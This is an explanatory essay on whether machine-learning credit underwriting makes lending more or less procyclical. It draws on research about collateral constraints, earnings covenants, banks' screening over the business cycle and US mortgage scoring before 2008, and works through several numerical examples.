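# Does machine learning underwriting amplify or dampen credit cycles?

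## How lending rises and falls with the economy, and where a model enters

A credit cycle is the recurring rise and fall in how much lenders lend and how easy it is to borrow. It tends to move with the wider economy. In good years lenders approve more applicants and offer them larger sums, and in recessions they pull back. Economists call credit that behaves this way procyclical. The pullback also affects people who never applied for a loan, because a firm that cannot borrow buys less from its suppliers and may lay off staff.

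Underwriting is the decision whether to lend to an applicant, how much and at what price. Banks have long based it on loan officers' judgement and on collateral, which is property that a borrower pledges and the lender may seize if the loan goes unpaid. Many lenders now rely largely on machine learning models, which use records of past loans to estimate how likely a new borrower is to default. Some of these lenders are fintechs, which work mainly online and underwrite with automated models. Others are big tech lenders, which belong to large platform companies and use the platforms' records of merchants' sales.

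This change could plausibly make lending swing either more or less with the economy. Property prices rise in booms and fall in busts, and lending against property follows them, so a lender that looks at a shop's sales instead may be steadier. But sales also fall in a recession, often faster than property prices do, and a lender that monitors them daily can withdraw credit within days. A model trained only on data from good years may also lend too freely until a bad year comes.

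### The collateral limit

*Credit Cycles* (Kiyotaki and Moore, 1997) gives the classic account of how collateral ties borrowing to asset prices. In the model, farmers borrow to buy land. Only the farmer who planted a crop can bring it in, so a farmer with large debts can threaten to walk away and bargain the debt down to what the land alone would fetch. Creditors know this in advance, so they limit each loan to keep the repayment within that amount. The limit is R·b ≤ q·k, where b is the loan, R is one plus the interest rate, k is the amount of land and q is the price of land when the loan falls due. A footnote adds a cost of selling seized land, which lowers the limit to a fraction of the land's value. This is the familiar form of the rule, as when a mortgage lender will advance 80% of the price of a house.

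Suppose a firm has assets of 100 and debt of 80, which leaves equity of 20, and its lender limits debt to 80% of assets. If asset prices fall by 10%, the assets are worth 90, the debt is still 80, and equity halves to 10. Under the limit, each unit of equity supports five units of assets, so equity of 10 supports assets of only 50. The firm must sell assets worth 40, almost half of what it owns, and use the money to cut its debt to 40.

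The same arithmetic applies when prices rise. If they rise by 10%, equity grows from 20 to 30, which supports assets of 150, so the firm can borrow another 40 to buy more.

Other firms with the same lender and the same assets are selling too. If their sales push prices down by a further 5%, the remaining assets of 50 are worth 47.5, equity drops to 7.5, and the firm can support only 37.5 of assets. It must sell another 10. In this loop, called the financial accelerator, falling asset values and net worth cut borrowing, which lowers spending and asset values again. The name comes from Ben Bernanke, Mark Gertler and Simon Gilchrist, whose 1999 version works through the price of credit rather than a hard ceiling. Lenders in their model must pay to find out what a defaulting borrower really has, so they charge more to borrowers with little of their own money at stake, and the surcharge grows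 when a recession shrinks that stake.

The mechanism in Kiyotaki and Moore is strong largely because buyers look ahead. Farmers who lose net worth this season will hold less land in later seasons, and buyers who expect this will pay less for land today. The price fall caused by these expectations exceeds the fall caused by this season's forced sales by a factor of one over the interest rate, so at 2% per period it is fifty times as large. A small, temporary bad harvest can therefore cause a large, lasting slump. The model assumes that all borrowing needs collateral, the supply of land is fixed and everyone foresees prices correctly, so it is much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

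The collateral limit seems to govern less borrowing than textbooks imply, at least among big companies. In *Anatomy of Corporate Borrowing Constraints*, Lian and Ma (2020) classified the debts of US non-financial firms by what creditors would be paid from in bankruptcy. By value, 20% rested on specific assets such as buildings and equipment, and 80% on the cash flow of the business as a going concern. Where assets did set the limit, lenders told Lian and Ma that they updated appraisals only one to three times a year, which slows the loop.

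For the median small firm in Lian and Ma's data, by contrast, lending against cash flow made up less than a tenth of debt. *Data, Collateral, and Implications for the Credit Cycle* (Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues, 2020) cites a Financial Stability Board survey in which 90% of US bank loans to small and medium-sized firms carry collateral, against 53% in China. Among business borrowers, fintech and big tech lenders mostly seek small firms. So where a model replaces collateral, it tends to do so in the part of the market where the accelerator should be strongest.

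### A limit that follows sales

Suppose a lender stops requiring collateral and lends each merchant up to two months of recorded sales. A firm with assets of 100 and sales of 40 a month can then borrow 80, the same as under the 80% rule. The two limits can diverge when asset values or sales change.

| Change in the economy | Limit at 80% of assets | Limit at two months of sales |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 80 |
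| Asset prices fall 10%, sales hold | 72 | 80 |
| Sales fall 30%, asset prices hold | 80 | 56 |
| Both fall | 72 | 56 |

Recent US history has examples of the middle rows. House prices fell 26% from their 2007 peak to their 2012 trough, according to Lambert (2023) in *Fortune*. An owner who could borrow 80 against a house worth 100 at the peak could borrow about 59 at the trough, whatever the owner's business was earning. In 2020, the pandemic kept customers away from shops and restaurants, but house prices rose 10.8% between the last quarter of 2019 and the last quarter of 2020, according to the Federal Housing Finance Agency's *U.S. House Prices Rise 10.8 Percent over the Last Year*. The same 80% rule would have let an owner borrow almost 89 against a house worth 100 before the rise. A loan limit based on sales would have been gentler than the 80% rule in the first episode for any merchant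 whose sales held up, and much harsher in the second.

The sales limit does remove the loop through asset prices. When a lender cuts credit and a firm sells a building, the lower price of buildings no longer reduces what neighbouring firms can borrow. Lian and Ma ran the Kiyotaki and Moore model twice from the same level of debt, once with the usual collateral limit and once with a limit set at a multiple of earnings. After the same shock, the effect on output and on the capital of constrained firms was about one tenth as large under the earnings limit. With a mix of firms in the proportions they found in US data, it was about one fifth as large.

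That is the best theoretical argument for expecting data-based lending to calm the cycle, but it assumes that producers always find buyers. It therefore leaves out recessions that start with customers staying at home, which are the kind in which credit limits based on sales restrict borrowing. Such a recession adds a second feedback loop, through sales. A shop that loses its credit line orders less stock, so its supplier's recorded sales fall, and the supplier's credit limit falls with them. We need evidence to determine how strong this second loop is.

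Some of that evidence comes from large companies, whose loan contracts have long contained a similar rule. Drechsel (2022), in *Earnings-Based Borrowing Constraints and Macroeconomic Fluctuations*, looked at 21,730 US corporate loan deals from 1994 to 2017 that had at least one covenant, a condition the borrower must keep to during the life of the loan. By value, about 61% of the deals capped the borrower's total debt at a multiple of its annual earnings, on average 4.58 times. The typical multiple hardly changed in recessions, but earnings did, and borrowing moved with them. Among large firms with such covenants, Lian and Ma found that an extra dollar of earnings went with about 28 cents more of net new debt, and that the link was stronger when the economy was weak. From 2007 to 2009 the earnings of these firms fell by $123 billion. Lian and Ma estimate that, because of the covenants, this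 fall reduced new debt by $37.3 billion, or 11.8% of the total decline in debt issuance among listed firms. So a limit tied to income is procyclical too, though it explains a modest share of the decline in that recession.

*Credit Cycles and Business Cycles* (Azariadis, 2018) finds that between 1981 and 2012 the unsecured debt of US firms was strongly procyclical and tended to move ahead of GDP, while secured debt did not rise and fall with the economy. The World Economic Forum's *How do different types of debt affect the business cycle?* (2015) gives correlations with GDP of 0.7 for unsecured debt and −0.05 for secured debt. These correlations cover listed companies and mix what lenders offered with what firms wanted. As Lian and Ma stress, "unsecured" is also a different category from "based on cash flow", since a lender can take a claim on a whole company and still look to its earnings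 for repayment. Even so, the correlations do not support simply equating collateral with instability.

Drechsel's results help reconcile the two sides by showing that the answer can depend on the shock. When technical progress makes new equipment cheaper, firms earn more, but the equipment they already own and could pledge as collateral loses value. In US data, firms with earnings covenants borrowed more after such a shock, while firms that borrowed against collateral borrowed less. If most shocks were of this kind, credit would rise and fall with output under an earnings limit and move against output under a collateral limit. After a property crash, credit would instead follow output more closely under a collateral limit. Gambacorta and colleagues found hints of a calmer credit cycle at Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, where lending followed each merchant's own transactions more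 than local house prices. However, their loan data cover only January 2017 to April 2019, and they wrote that a full assessment needs a complete cycle.

### How a lender builds the model

A fixed rule like two months of sales needs no machine learning. In practice, lenders use a model to decide who qualifies and on what terms, and the way they build it creates more ways the economy can affect those decisions. *PDx* (2025), a paper on default forecasting in digital lending, describes the usual sequence as data collection and cleaning, training, validation, deployment and monitoring.

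The lender starts with loans it has already made and gathers what it knew about each borrower on the day of the application, such as a credit bureau file or the flow of money through a bank account. *The Use of Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2021), a guide from FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that tests financial technology, divides the possible inputs into credit records, financial data from outside the credit file, and non-financial data such as phone use. Bank account data can be more detailed and more current than a bureau file, which makes them attractive for judging small firms and means they reflect a downturn sooner.

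The lender next needs a label for each loan, a record of whether the borrower repaid, which takes time to collect. Suppose a lender tracks every loan for a year and counts 90 days of missed payments as a default. If it trains a model in January 2026, the training data can't include any loan made after January 2025, and most of the loans will be older than that. Labels also exist only for people who got a loan, so lenders can only use statistical methods to guess how rejected applicants would have fared.

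Training means searching for the combination of inputs that best predicts the label. FinRegLab describes decision trees as a common choice. A simple tree might split applicants by whether their credit score is at least 700, then by how much of their existing credit they have used, and so on until it reaches a prediction. One tree is crude, so lenders often use gradient boosting, which builds a second tree to predict the errors of the first, a third to predict the errors that remain, and so on, then adds up the weighted results. The output is a predicted chance of default for each new applicant. Because the model is trained on past repayment, relying on its predictions means assuming that new applicants will repay as similar borrowers did in the years the data cover.

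The lender, not the model, then chooses a cutoff and a price. Suppose a lender earns 6 on a repaid loan of 100, after funding costs, and loses 60 on one that defaults. It breaks even when the chance of default p is about 9.1%, the solution to 6 × (1 − p) = 60 × p. If higher funding costs cut the margin from 6 to 4, the break-even point drops to about 6.3%. Unless it raises its rates, the lender now rejects an applicant with an 8% chance of default, although neither the applicant's record nor the model has changed. If the model estimates that applicant's chance of default at 8% when the true figure in a recession is 16%, a lender using the old cutoff approves the loan and loses money on average.

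A more accurate model does not determine how much credit a lender supplies, either. *CADENCE* (2026), a paper about forecasting a business's next transactions for use in underwriting, replaced an older method inside a credit model with new measures of recurring payments. The lender could then approve 18.2% more applicants for the same losses, or keep approvals the same and cut losses by 13.1%. That is a business decision, and a lender may well make it differently in a boom than in a slump. FinRegLab notes that lenders revise cutoffs and credit lines as economic conditions change, and use machine learning to help them do it.

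### Four channels

At four points in these steps, replacing a loan officer and a property appraisal with a model can change how lending moves with the economy.

A lender can tie the credit limit to an asset price, a firm's sales, or a predicted chance of default that draws on both.

Another is the lender's training data. If every loan in it dates from an expansion, the model has no examples of how borrowers default in a recession, and it will tend to understate risk just when lending is at its height. Retraining after the losses arrive can make the model overstate risk instead. A model trained on data from a full cycle may be steadier than a loan officer whose memory of the last recession has faded.

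How quickly a lender reacts also matters. A bank that reappraises property once a year and checks covenants each quarter is slow to notice trouble, but also slow to cut off a firm whose bad month turns out to be temporary. A platform that sees every sale can react at once, which may let it stop lending to failing firms before losses build up. But if sales fall suddenly across the economy, it may also stop lending to thousands of sound merchants in the same week.

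The last is who funds the loans. Banks fund their loans largely with deposits, which are insured up to a limit and tend to stay put in a recession. Many fintech lenders sell their loans to investors or borrow from them, and investors can suddenly stop buying. In the example above, more expensive funding alone was enough to shut out an applicant.

In real episodes, several of these usually change at once. If an online lender stops lending in a crisis because its investors have left, that is not evidence that its model was procyclical. Nor does a lender's good performance in a mild year show that its training data would be adequate in a severe one.

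### What counts as amplifying

Machine learning underwriting amplifies the credit cycle if the supply of credit moves more with the economy than it would have under the lending it replaced, and dampens the cycle if supply moves less. If bank lending to small firms falls by 3% whenever local output falls by 1%, its elasticity to output is 3. A model-based lender that took over those borrowers with an elasticity of 2 would dampen the cycle, even though it would also lend less in recessions.

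The comparison therefore depends on what credit the borrower would otherwise have used. A merchant who would otherwise have mortgaged a home is no longer limited by collateral, so the accelerator argument applies in full. Someone who takes an online personal loan would more likely have used a credit card, which requires no collateral, so the argument barely applies. Borrowers whom no bank would have served had no credit to replace, so any lending to them that shrinks in a recession adds a swing that did not exist before, although they may well prefer unsteady credit to no credit.

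The definition also refers to supply, which can't be measured from the amount of lending alone. Loans outstanding fall in a recession partly because lenders refuse applicants and partly because fewer firms want to expand. The Federal Reserve asks banks about the two separately in its survey. GlobeSt's *AI Exposure Emerges as Factor in Bank Lending Decisions* (2026) reported survey results in which banks' standards for commercial property loans were broadly stable while demand for construction loans rose slightly, so any rise in construction lending would be weak evidence of a change in underwriting.

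Researchers have a few ways to tell weaker demand for loans from tighter lending. If the interest rate and the volume of loans fall together, weaker demand is the likelier cause, and if the rate rises while volume falls, lenders have probably tightened. Comparing lenders who face the same borrowers at the same moment is a better test. *Data vs collateral* (2020), the working paper behind the Ant Group study, takes a step in this direction by controlling for demand, and still finds that big tech credit does not move with local business conditions.

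When a lender bases credit limits on sales, it is harder than usual to separate the supply of credit from the demand for it, because a fall in a merchant's sales lowers both the limit the lender offers and the merchant's need to borrow for new stock. Lenders' limits and approvals, where researchers can get them, are therefore a better guide to supply than the amounts borrowers draw.

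## How banks' own judgement of borrowers changes in booms

Whether machine underwriting steadies the credit cycle depends on how the banks it replaces behave. According to an old bankers' maxim, banks make their bad loans in good times, and economists explain this in two main ways. Banks may check borrowers less carefully in a boom because checking seems less worth the cost, or they may expect the good times to last. A lender that collects data cheaply and continuously could keep checking borrowers carefully in a boom but still expect the good times to last.

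### How well banks rank borrowers

Banks keep their opinions of borrowers private, which long prevented researchers from testing how good those opinions are. Howes and Weitzner (2025), in *Bank Information Production Over the Business Cycle*, used confidential data that the Federal Reserve collects for its stress tests. Each quarter, large US banks report every corporate loan of at least $1 million, with their own estimate of the chance that the borrower will default. The estimate draws on hard information, which a bank can record as numbers, and soft information, the judgements its staff form through contact with the borrower. The sample has 104,111 new loans made to private firms between late 2014 and the end of 2021, of which 1,176 defaulted within two years.

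Howes and Weitzner measured how well the banks' estimates ranked borrowers, using the AUC ("area under the curve"). The AUC is the probability that a bank had given a higher chance of default to a randomly chosen loan that defaulted than to a randomly chosen loan that did not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking would score 1. The banks scored 0.703 overall.

The next step was to split the loans by whether unemployment in the borrower's county was above or below that county's median for the period.

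| New loans | AUC when unemployment was low | AUC when unemployment was high |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.681 | 0.724 |
| Largest quarter by size | 0.676 | 0.755 |
| Smallest quarter by size | 0.686 | 0.646 |
| Highest quarter by expected loss | 0.655 | 0.761 |
| Lowest quarter by expected loss | 0.552 | 0.592 |

The banks would have ranked about 724 of every 1,000 such pairs correctly in bad times and 681 in good times. The gap is wider when Howes and Weitzner leave out loans made after 2019, so the pandemic does not explain it. Some of the gap could be a statistical artefact, because borrowers are easier to rank when their risks are more spread out, but in simulations that effect accounts for about 11 of the 43 pairs.

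House prices made a bigger difference than unemployment. When local house prices were growing faster than the county's median rate, the AUC was 0.655, against 0.744 when they were growing more slowly or falling. Among loans made when unemployment was low, the AUCs were 0.652 and 0.701. Banks seem to know least about their borrowers in booms that come with rising property prices.

One possible reason, which Becker, Bos and Roszbach proposed for a similar pattern at a Swedish bank, is that a downturn exposes weak firms without any effort by the bank. Howes and Weitzner argue instead that banks work harder to assess borrowers when they have more to lose. If downturns only exposed weak firms, banks should have ranked small loans better in bad times too, and they did not. Conditions when a bank made a loan also affected how well it ranked that loan in later years, which suggests that the initial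 work mattered. Banks have little to lose on government-guaranteed loans, and Howes and Weitzner found an AUC 0.104 lower on these than on other loans, with no significant improvement in bad times. Nobody observed the loan officers at work, and the sample of guaranteed loans is small, but effort explains more of the pattern than exposure does.

Banks also lent less in bad times. In quarters of above-median unemployment, a county received 6.7% fewer new loans and 8.9% less by value, while the average estimated risk and interest rate of those loans hardly changed. This is consistent with banks rejecting a larger share of a riskier pool of applicants, though firms may also have applied for less credit.

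These results come from big banks' loans of $1 million or more, in a period whose only recession brought heavy government support. Fintech lenders mostly make much smaller loans. But banks ranked even the smallest quarter of the loans in this sample no better in bad times than in good times, so the loan officers whom fintechs replace may not be especially alert in either phase of the cycle.

Using the same data, Howes and Weitzner trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on seven facts about each loan and firm, such as size, debt and profitability. Its AUC was 0.681, and rose to 0.756 when they added the bank's own estimate as an eighth input. Banks therefore knew a good deal that the seven facts did not capture. A machine lender with only a firm's accounts would lack that knowledge, although one with daily payment data might recover part of it.

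### When collateral takes the place of checking

A bank might check borrowers less when property prices are high because it can recover more of its money if they default. Suppose a bank lends 100 to each applicant, one applicant in ten will default, and a thorough check that would catch every defaulter costs 1. If the bank can recover 95 by selling a defaulter's property, checking saves 5 on one loan in ten, or 0.5 per applicant, so the bank does better by skipping it. If property prices fall and the bank can recover only 60, checking saves 4 per applicant, four times what it costs.

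Asriyan, Laeven and Martín (2022), in *Collateral Booms and Information Depletion*, model this choice across a whole economy. Entrepreneurs borrow to run projects in a productive modern sector, and some projects allow the owner to take the income without repaying. Lenders can protect themselves by paying an expert to screen the project or by taking collateral. A screening result stays valid for the life of the project, so at any time the economy has a stock of projects that lenders know to be sound.

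When property prices rise, entrepreneurs can finance more unscreened projects. Those projects compete for workers with the screened ones, so wages rise, returns in the modern sector fall, and fewer projects are worth the cost of screening. Output grows throughout because money is moving out of less productive uses, so it is hard to notice that the stock of information is shrinking.

The stock of screened, sound projects changes slowly in both directions. In the example that Asriyan and colleagues simulate, a quarter of projects become obsolete each period and 40% of screened projects turn out to be sound. A stock of 100 sound projects therefore loses 25 each period, and replacing them takes 62.5 screenings. If a boom halves the number of screenings, the stock falls to 87.5 after one period and to about 66 after four. Rebuilding it in a single period would then take about 127 screenings, twice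 the normal number, and the cost of each rises as lenders run out of skilled experts.

When property prices fall, entrepreneurs lack collateral at a time when lenders know little about their projects. Output drops below the level where it eventually settles, and it drops further after a longer boom. When a boom starts with higher productivity instead, every project becomes more profitable, so lenders screen more, and the extra information softens the downturn.

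In Asriyan and colleagues' model, lenders if anything screen too much in booms. Everyone foresees that screened projects will be valuable in a bust, and the price of those projects reflects this. But each new screened project also pushes up wages and crowds out unscreened ones. Screening can be too low if those who pay for it don't get its full benefit, for instance if screening today makes everyone better at it tomorrow. By this reasoning, a machine lender that kept screening through a boom would make credit steadier but would not necessarily make the economy better off.

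Asriyan and colleagues tested the link between collateral and information in listed US firms from 1993 to 2016, using the length of a firm's relationship with its main banks as a measure of how much lenders knew about it. When the value of a firm's property rose by one standard deviation, the relationship was 13.5% of a standard deviation shorter. The effect held when they used only the price changes that interest rates produce in places with little land to build on, which helps to rule out local booms as the cause. Relationship length is a loose measure, though, since a firm with valuable property may change banks simply because more banks want its business. More direct evidence comes from Lisowsky, Minnis and Sutherland, who found that US banks collected significantly fewer audited accounts from construction firms during the pre-2008 housing boom.

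### Rejected borrowers apply elsewhere

A bank's checks also affect other banks, because an applicant whom one bank turns down can try the next. Fishman, Parker and Straub (2020), in *A Dynamic Theory of Lending Standards*, model a market in which banks cannot see earlier rejections. If every bank checks, the weak borrowers they reject apply again, which worsens the pool of applicants and gives each bank more reason to check. Weak borrowers get loans and leave the pool if no bank checks, so it stays good enough that checking is not worthwhile.

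Suppose 95% of new borrowers are sound and a loan to a weak one loses the bank 10. A check costs 0.9 and catches 90% of weak applicants, and a borrower has about ten chances to apply before giving up. On average, a check saves 9 times the share of weak applicants, so it pays only when that share is above 10%. If no bank checks, the share stays at 5% and checking isn't worth the cost. If all banks check, rejected borrowers apply again, which raises the share in the model to about 22% and makes checking worthwhile, so either state can last indefinitely.

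A temporary shock that lifts the share of weak borrowers above 10% can therefore move the market from easy to tight standards and leave it there after the shock passes, with less lending and higher interest rates. Even when the market is returning to easy standards, recovery can be slow because sound borrowers who expect rates to fall have a reason to wait, and banks that would meet mostly weak applicants hold back. Fishman and colleagues conclude that standards can be too tight, because no bank accounts for the harm its rejections do to others, and that temporary government loan guarantees can help if they come early enough.

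The result depends heavily on what happens to rejected borrowers. In a rival model by Farboodi and Kondor, rejected borrowers go bankrupt and leave the pool, and tight standards raise the quality of new borrowers. Both effects improve the pool, and the market can swing back and forth between tight and loose standards.

### Over-optimism

Lenders in these models understand the odds they face. *Diagnostic Expectations and Credit Cycles* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2017) instead assumes that lenders make a common error of judgement. People tend to overestimate how many Irish people have red hair, because the trait is much more common in Ireland (about 10%) than worldwide (about 1%). In the same way, lenders who hear good economic news give too much weight to the good outcomes it has made more likely, and neglect the bad ones.

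Suppose good news lowers the true chance of default from 4% to 3%. A lender who overreacts might estimate it at 2.5% and lend too cheaply. If the next quarter brings no news, the overreaction fades, the estimate goes back to 3%, and the lender raises its rates, although no borrower has become riskier. A credit boom can therefore end without any bad news.

Bordalo and colleagues looked for this pattern in a survey of about 40 forecasters at major financial institutions, who predicted the gap between the yields on medium-grade corporate bonds and on US Treasury bonds. Between 1999 and 2014, the forecasters made errors that could be predicted from past data, which would not have happened if they had used all the information they had. When the gap had been one percentage point wider over the past year, they expected it to be 0.65 points wider over the next, but it was only 0.39 points wider.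 They expected current conditions to persist more than they did, so they were too optimistic when the gap was narrow, as in 1999–2000 and 2005–2008.

Bordalo and colleagues acknowledge that this is too little data for a strict test. Forecasts of bond yields also differ from a loan officer's judgement of a shop or a factory. Other studies they cite are more directly about banks. Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz found that US banks whose lending grew fast went on to have worse loans and lower returns. Baron and Xiong found in 20 developed countries that an expansion of bank credit made a later crash in bank shares more likely.

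The AUC cannot detect over-optimism because it depends only on the order of the estimates. If a bank halved every estimate of default risk in a boom, its AUC would stay the same, but its estimates would no longer be calibrated, meaning that they would no longer match the rate at which loans default. The banks that Howes and Weitzner studied overestimated defaults on average. They put the chance of default at 1.63% a year, but only 1.13% of loans defaulted over two years. However, regulators tell banks to be conservative in these estimates, and the period had no wave of corporate defaults that might have shown the estimates to be too low.

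### What continuous data would change

In the model of Asriyan and colleagues, banks screen borrowers less in a boom partly because screening needs scarce experts. A platform that records its merchants' sales collects the same data in a boom as in a slump, at almost no extra cost, and does not have to hire anyone when property prices fall. It could keep lending to sound merchants whose property has lost value, at the time when banks know least about such borrowers. If the platform takes no collateral, rising property prices also give it little reason to check borrowers less.

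Cheaper checks would also change the market in Fishman and colleagues' model. In the example above, if data cut the cost of a check from 0.9 to below 0.45, every bank would check even when only 5% of applicants were weak. The easy state would disappear, so a temporary shock could no longer move the market from one state to the other. Standards would be steadier because they would always be tight. If only some lenders had the data, the borrowers they rejected would go to lenders without it.

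Over-optimism is harder to remove. A model's estimates for a given borrower stay the same until the lender retrains it, so one good quarter does not change them. But a model trained only on boom years still tends to understate risk, and it has few failures to help it distinguish weak borrowers from strong ones. Even Howes and Weitzner's sample, which includes a recession, had only about one default for every 89 loans. A lender old enough to have records from a recession can train on those too, but a young one has none. Rising property prices make the records look even better, because an owner who cannot keep up the payments can often sell or refinance, and the lender's data then show a loan repaid in full.

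## US mortgage scoring before the 2008 crisis

The US housing boom and bust of the 2000s is the one full credit cycle in which statistical underwriting was already widespread. Lenders had adopted the models in the 1990s. They were much simpler than today's, usually a regression on a few facts about the borrower and the loan. Economists still disagree about how much they contributed to the boom. There is good evidence that such models badly understated defaults on loans made near the peak, but less agreement about why.

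### From rules to scores

Until about 1990, mortgage underwriters compared each application with fixed limits, including limits on the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the house's value) and the debt-to-income ratio (monthly debt payments as a share of monthly income). They could easily approve applications that met every limit. For the rest, they had to judge whether, say, a large down payment made up for a high debt-to-income ratio. Defaults are rare, so few underwriters saw enough of them to learn how to weigh these factors against each other.

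In the early 1990s, several lenders tried to program computers to copy their underwriters' reasoning. Foote, Loewenstein and Willen (2019), in *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015*, describe this as a dead end, because underwriters relied on intuition that was hard to write down and may not have been any good. Other firms pooled records of many past loans and estimated which facts predicted default. These included the borrower's stake in the house and the FICO credit score, which summarises how someone has handled earlier debts. Freddie Mac, which like Fannie Mae is a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, found that borrowers with scores below 620 were more than 18 times as likely to face foreclosure as those above 660.

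The debt-to-income ratio did little to predict default. Foote and colleagues explain that borrowers mostly default after a sudden loss of income, especially when they owe more than the house is worth and can't pay off the loan by selling it. Someone who loses her job cannot make the payments, whether they used to take 30% of her income or 45%.

Freddie Mac put these findings into a one-page worksheet that assigned each loan risk units and passed loans with 15 or fewer. In one example from Foote and colleagues, a borrower with a 10% deposit and a credit score above 790 passed with 14 units, although debt payments took more than half of her income. In another, a borrower with the same deposit, much lower debt payments and a score of 640 failed with 17.

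Freddie Mac compared the worksheet with its own underwriters on about 1,000 loans it had bought from one lender. The underwriters took six months to review the loans, while scoring a sample of 700 with the worksheet took a few hours. Each method passed about half of the loans, but they often passed different ones. Over the next three years, the foreclosure rate among loans that failed the worksheet was almost three times the rate among those that passed. The loans that the underwriters rejected did no worse than the ones they approved.

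In 1995, Freddie Mac released Loan Prospector and Fannie Mae released Desktop Underwriter, software that lenders could run themselves. Freddie Mac researchers later ran the same group of loans through two versions of Loan Prospector.

| Method | Share of loans accepted | Serious delinquency among accepted loans (whole group = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Human underwriters | 51.6% | 1.04 |
| Loan Prospector, 1995 | 44.8% | about 0.2 |
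| Loan Prospector, 2000 | over 87% | 0.70 |

As Freddie Mac gained confidence in the software, it used most of the improvement in ranking to accept more borrowers. It could instead have bought almost as many loans as before with about a fifth of the delinquency rate. It accepted more borrowers during a long expansion, and the delinquency rates in the comparison also came from good years.

### Did the technology cause the boom?

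Foote and colleagues examined whether looser standards had changed the relationship between income and mortgage size. People with higher incomes take out larger mortgages. If lenders relax income limits, the borrowers those limits held back can borrow more. Most of these borrowers have low incomes, so mortgage size should rise less steeply with income.

Foote and colleagues measured this slope each year in the records lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act and in a government survey that included about 35,000 recent home buyers between 1985 and 2013. The slope flattened during the 1990s, as they would expect if the new software had loosened income limits. Home ownership rose most among young people who had been to college, whose incomes tend to start low and rise later.

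During the 2000s boom, the slope stopped falling, and mortgages grew by similar proportions at all income levels. Foote and colleagues conclude that the boom came from a widespread belief that house prices would keep rising, which made buyers want larger loans and lenders more willing to make them. On this view, technology loosened credit modestly a decade earlier and did not start the boom. In an earlier version of the paper, Foote, Loewenstein and Willen (2018) give technology a secondary role in the boom, because faster underwriting may have made it easier for borrowers and lenders to act on their optimism.

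Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2025, revised 2026) find a larger role for technology in *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption*. They compare lenders that adopted Loan Prospector early with lenders that adopted Desktop Underwriter at the same time. Loan Prospector used new, statistically based rules from the start, whereas Desktop Underwriter at first only automated Fannie Mae's existing guidelines. Most lenders chose the system of the company they already sold loans to, so the comparison separates the effect of the new rules from the effect of automation.

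Among loans in the same ZIP code to borrowers with similar incomes, adopting Loan Prospector raised the share above 2.5 times income by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 22%. House prices rose an extra 1.8% by 1996 in ZIP codes where Loan Prospector's early users had a market share 4.4 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher. Prices there had not been growing faster beforehand. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that Desktop Underwriter's early users had no significant effect on prices compared with similar lenders that used neither system, so the rules probably mattered more than the automation.

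These results weaken Foote and colleagues' inference from the slope. The new rules increased borrowing about equally at all income levels, so similar growth across incomes in the 2000s does not rule out looser standards as a cause. Adoption was also slow, which brings the effect closer to the start of the boom. Lenders ran less than a quarter of eligible loans through either system in the first half of 1997, and just over 60% in 2001.

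Johnson and Tzur-Ilan extrapolate from their local estimates that the two systems together could have raised national house prices by 16% between 1993 and 2005. The calculation assumes that later adopters had the same effect as early ones, and that local effects add up across the country. The local effects might not add up, because if the supply of money for mortgages is limited, easier standards everywhere would push up interest rates, which would offset part of the gain. Their local estimates are much more reliable than the national one.

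Optimism and looser standards can also reinforce each other. Brueckner, Calem and Nakamura (2011) argue that lenders who expect house prices to rise worry less about default and lend to riskier borrowers, whose demand then pushes prices up further.

### A default model applied to later loans

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, measured how far a model fitted before the boom would have misjudged loans made during it. They studied subprime mortgages, which are mostly loans to people with recent credit problems. Lenders securitised many of these loans by selling them into pools, and investors bought claims on the pools' payments. The securitised share of new subprime loans rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006.

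Rajan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, to securitised loans made from 1997 to 2000. It predicted the chance of default within two years from the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate, the loan type, whether the loan carried a penalty for early repayment, and whether the borrower had fully documented income and assets. The researchers then applied the model, with its weights unchanged, to loans made from 2001 to 2006.

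The model predicted too few defaults among the loans made in each year, and the error grew over time. It predicted that about 6% of 2004 loans would default, but 13.9% did. For 2006 loans, the predicted rate was 25.5 percentage points too low. Errors were larger for borrowers with low credit scores and small down payments. For loans made in 2003 and later, they were also larger when borrowers had not fully documented their income and assets.

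A model can do badly on later loans just because the future is hard to predict. Rajan and colleagues tested for this by fitting a model to low-documentation loans from the late 1990s and applying it to similar loans made in 1999 and 2000, before securitisation grew rapidly. The average error was close to zero, so a gap of one or two years between the training and test loans was not enough to make the model inaccurate on average.

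### Why lenders stopped checking

Rajan and colleagues attribute the failure to how little information lenders collected about applicants. Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score and the same deposit, and 20 of them will default. A loan officer who interviews them and phones their employers can identify 15 of the 20. A lender that keeps its loans has good reason to pay for this work. It rejects those 15 and makes 85 loans, of which 5 default, a rate of about 6%.

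Now suppose the lender sells its loans to investors who see only the score and the deposit. They pay the same price for all 100 loans, so the lender gains nothing from the interviews and loses 15 sales if it acts on them. It drops the interviews and lends to everyone, and 20% default. A model trained on the earlier loans still predicts 6%, because the applicants and their scores have not changed.

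In the formal model, a lender expects to sell a given fraction of its loans. It collects soft information, such as signs that a job is at risk or that an appraiser has inflated the value of a house, only if that fraction is low enough. Above that level, investors expect worse loans and pay less for them, but the lender still has no reason to check because it cannot prove to a buyer that it did. Lenders don't collect soft information on applicants whose hard information is very strong, however many loans they sell, so the old scoring model should keep working for those applicants. This matches the errors, which were smallest for borrowers with high scores and large deposits.

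Interest rate data also support this explanation. The credit score and the loan-to-value ratio explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates on new subprime loans in 1997 and almost 50% by 2006. Among borrowers with the same credit score, the spread of rates narrowed by about 6.8% a year for scores below 600 and by 2.5% a year for higher scores. Lenders seem to have stopped using other information about the weaker borrowers.

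In the published version, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) report that lenders came to set interest rates using only the variables they reported to investors, and that these rates became worse predictors of default as securitisation grew. They also put more weight on lenders' incentive to make loans that look good on the reported variables even when other facts point to a weak borrower.

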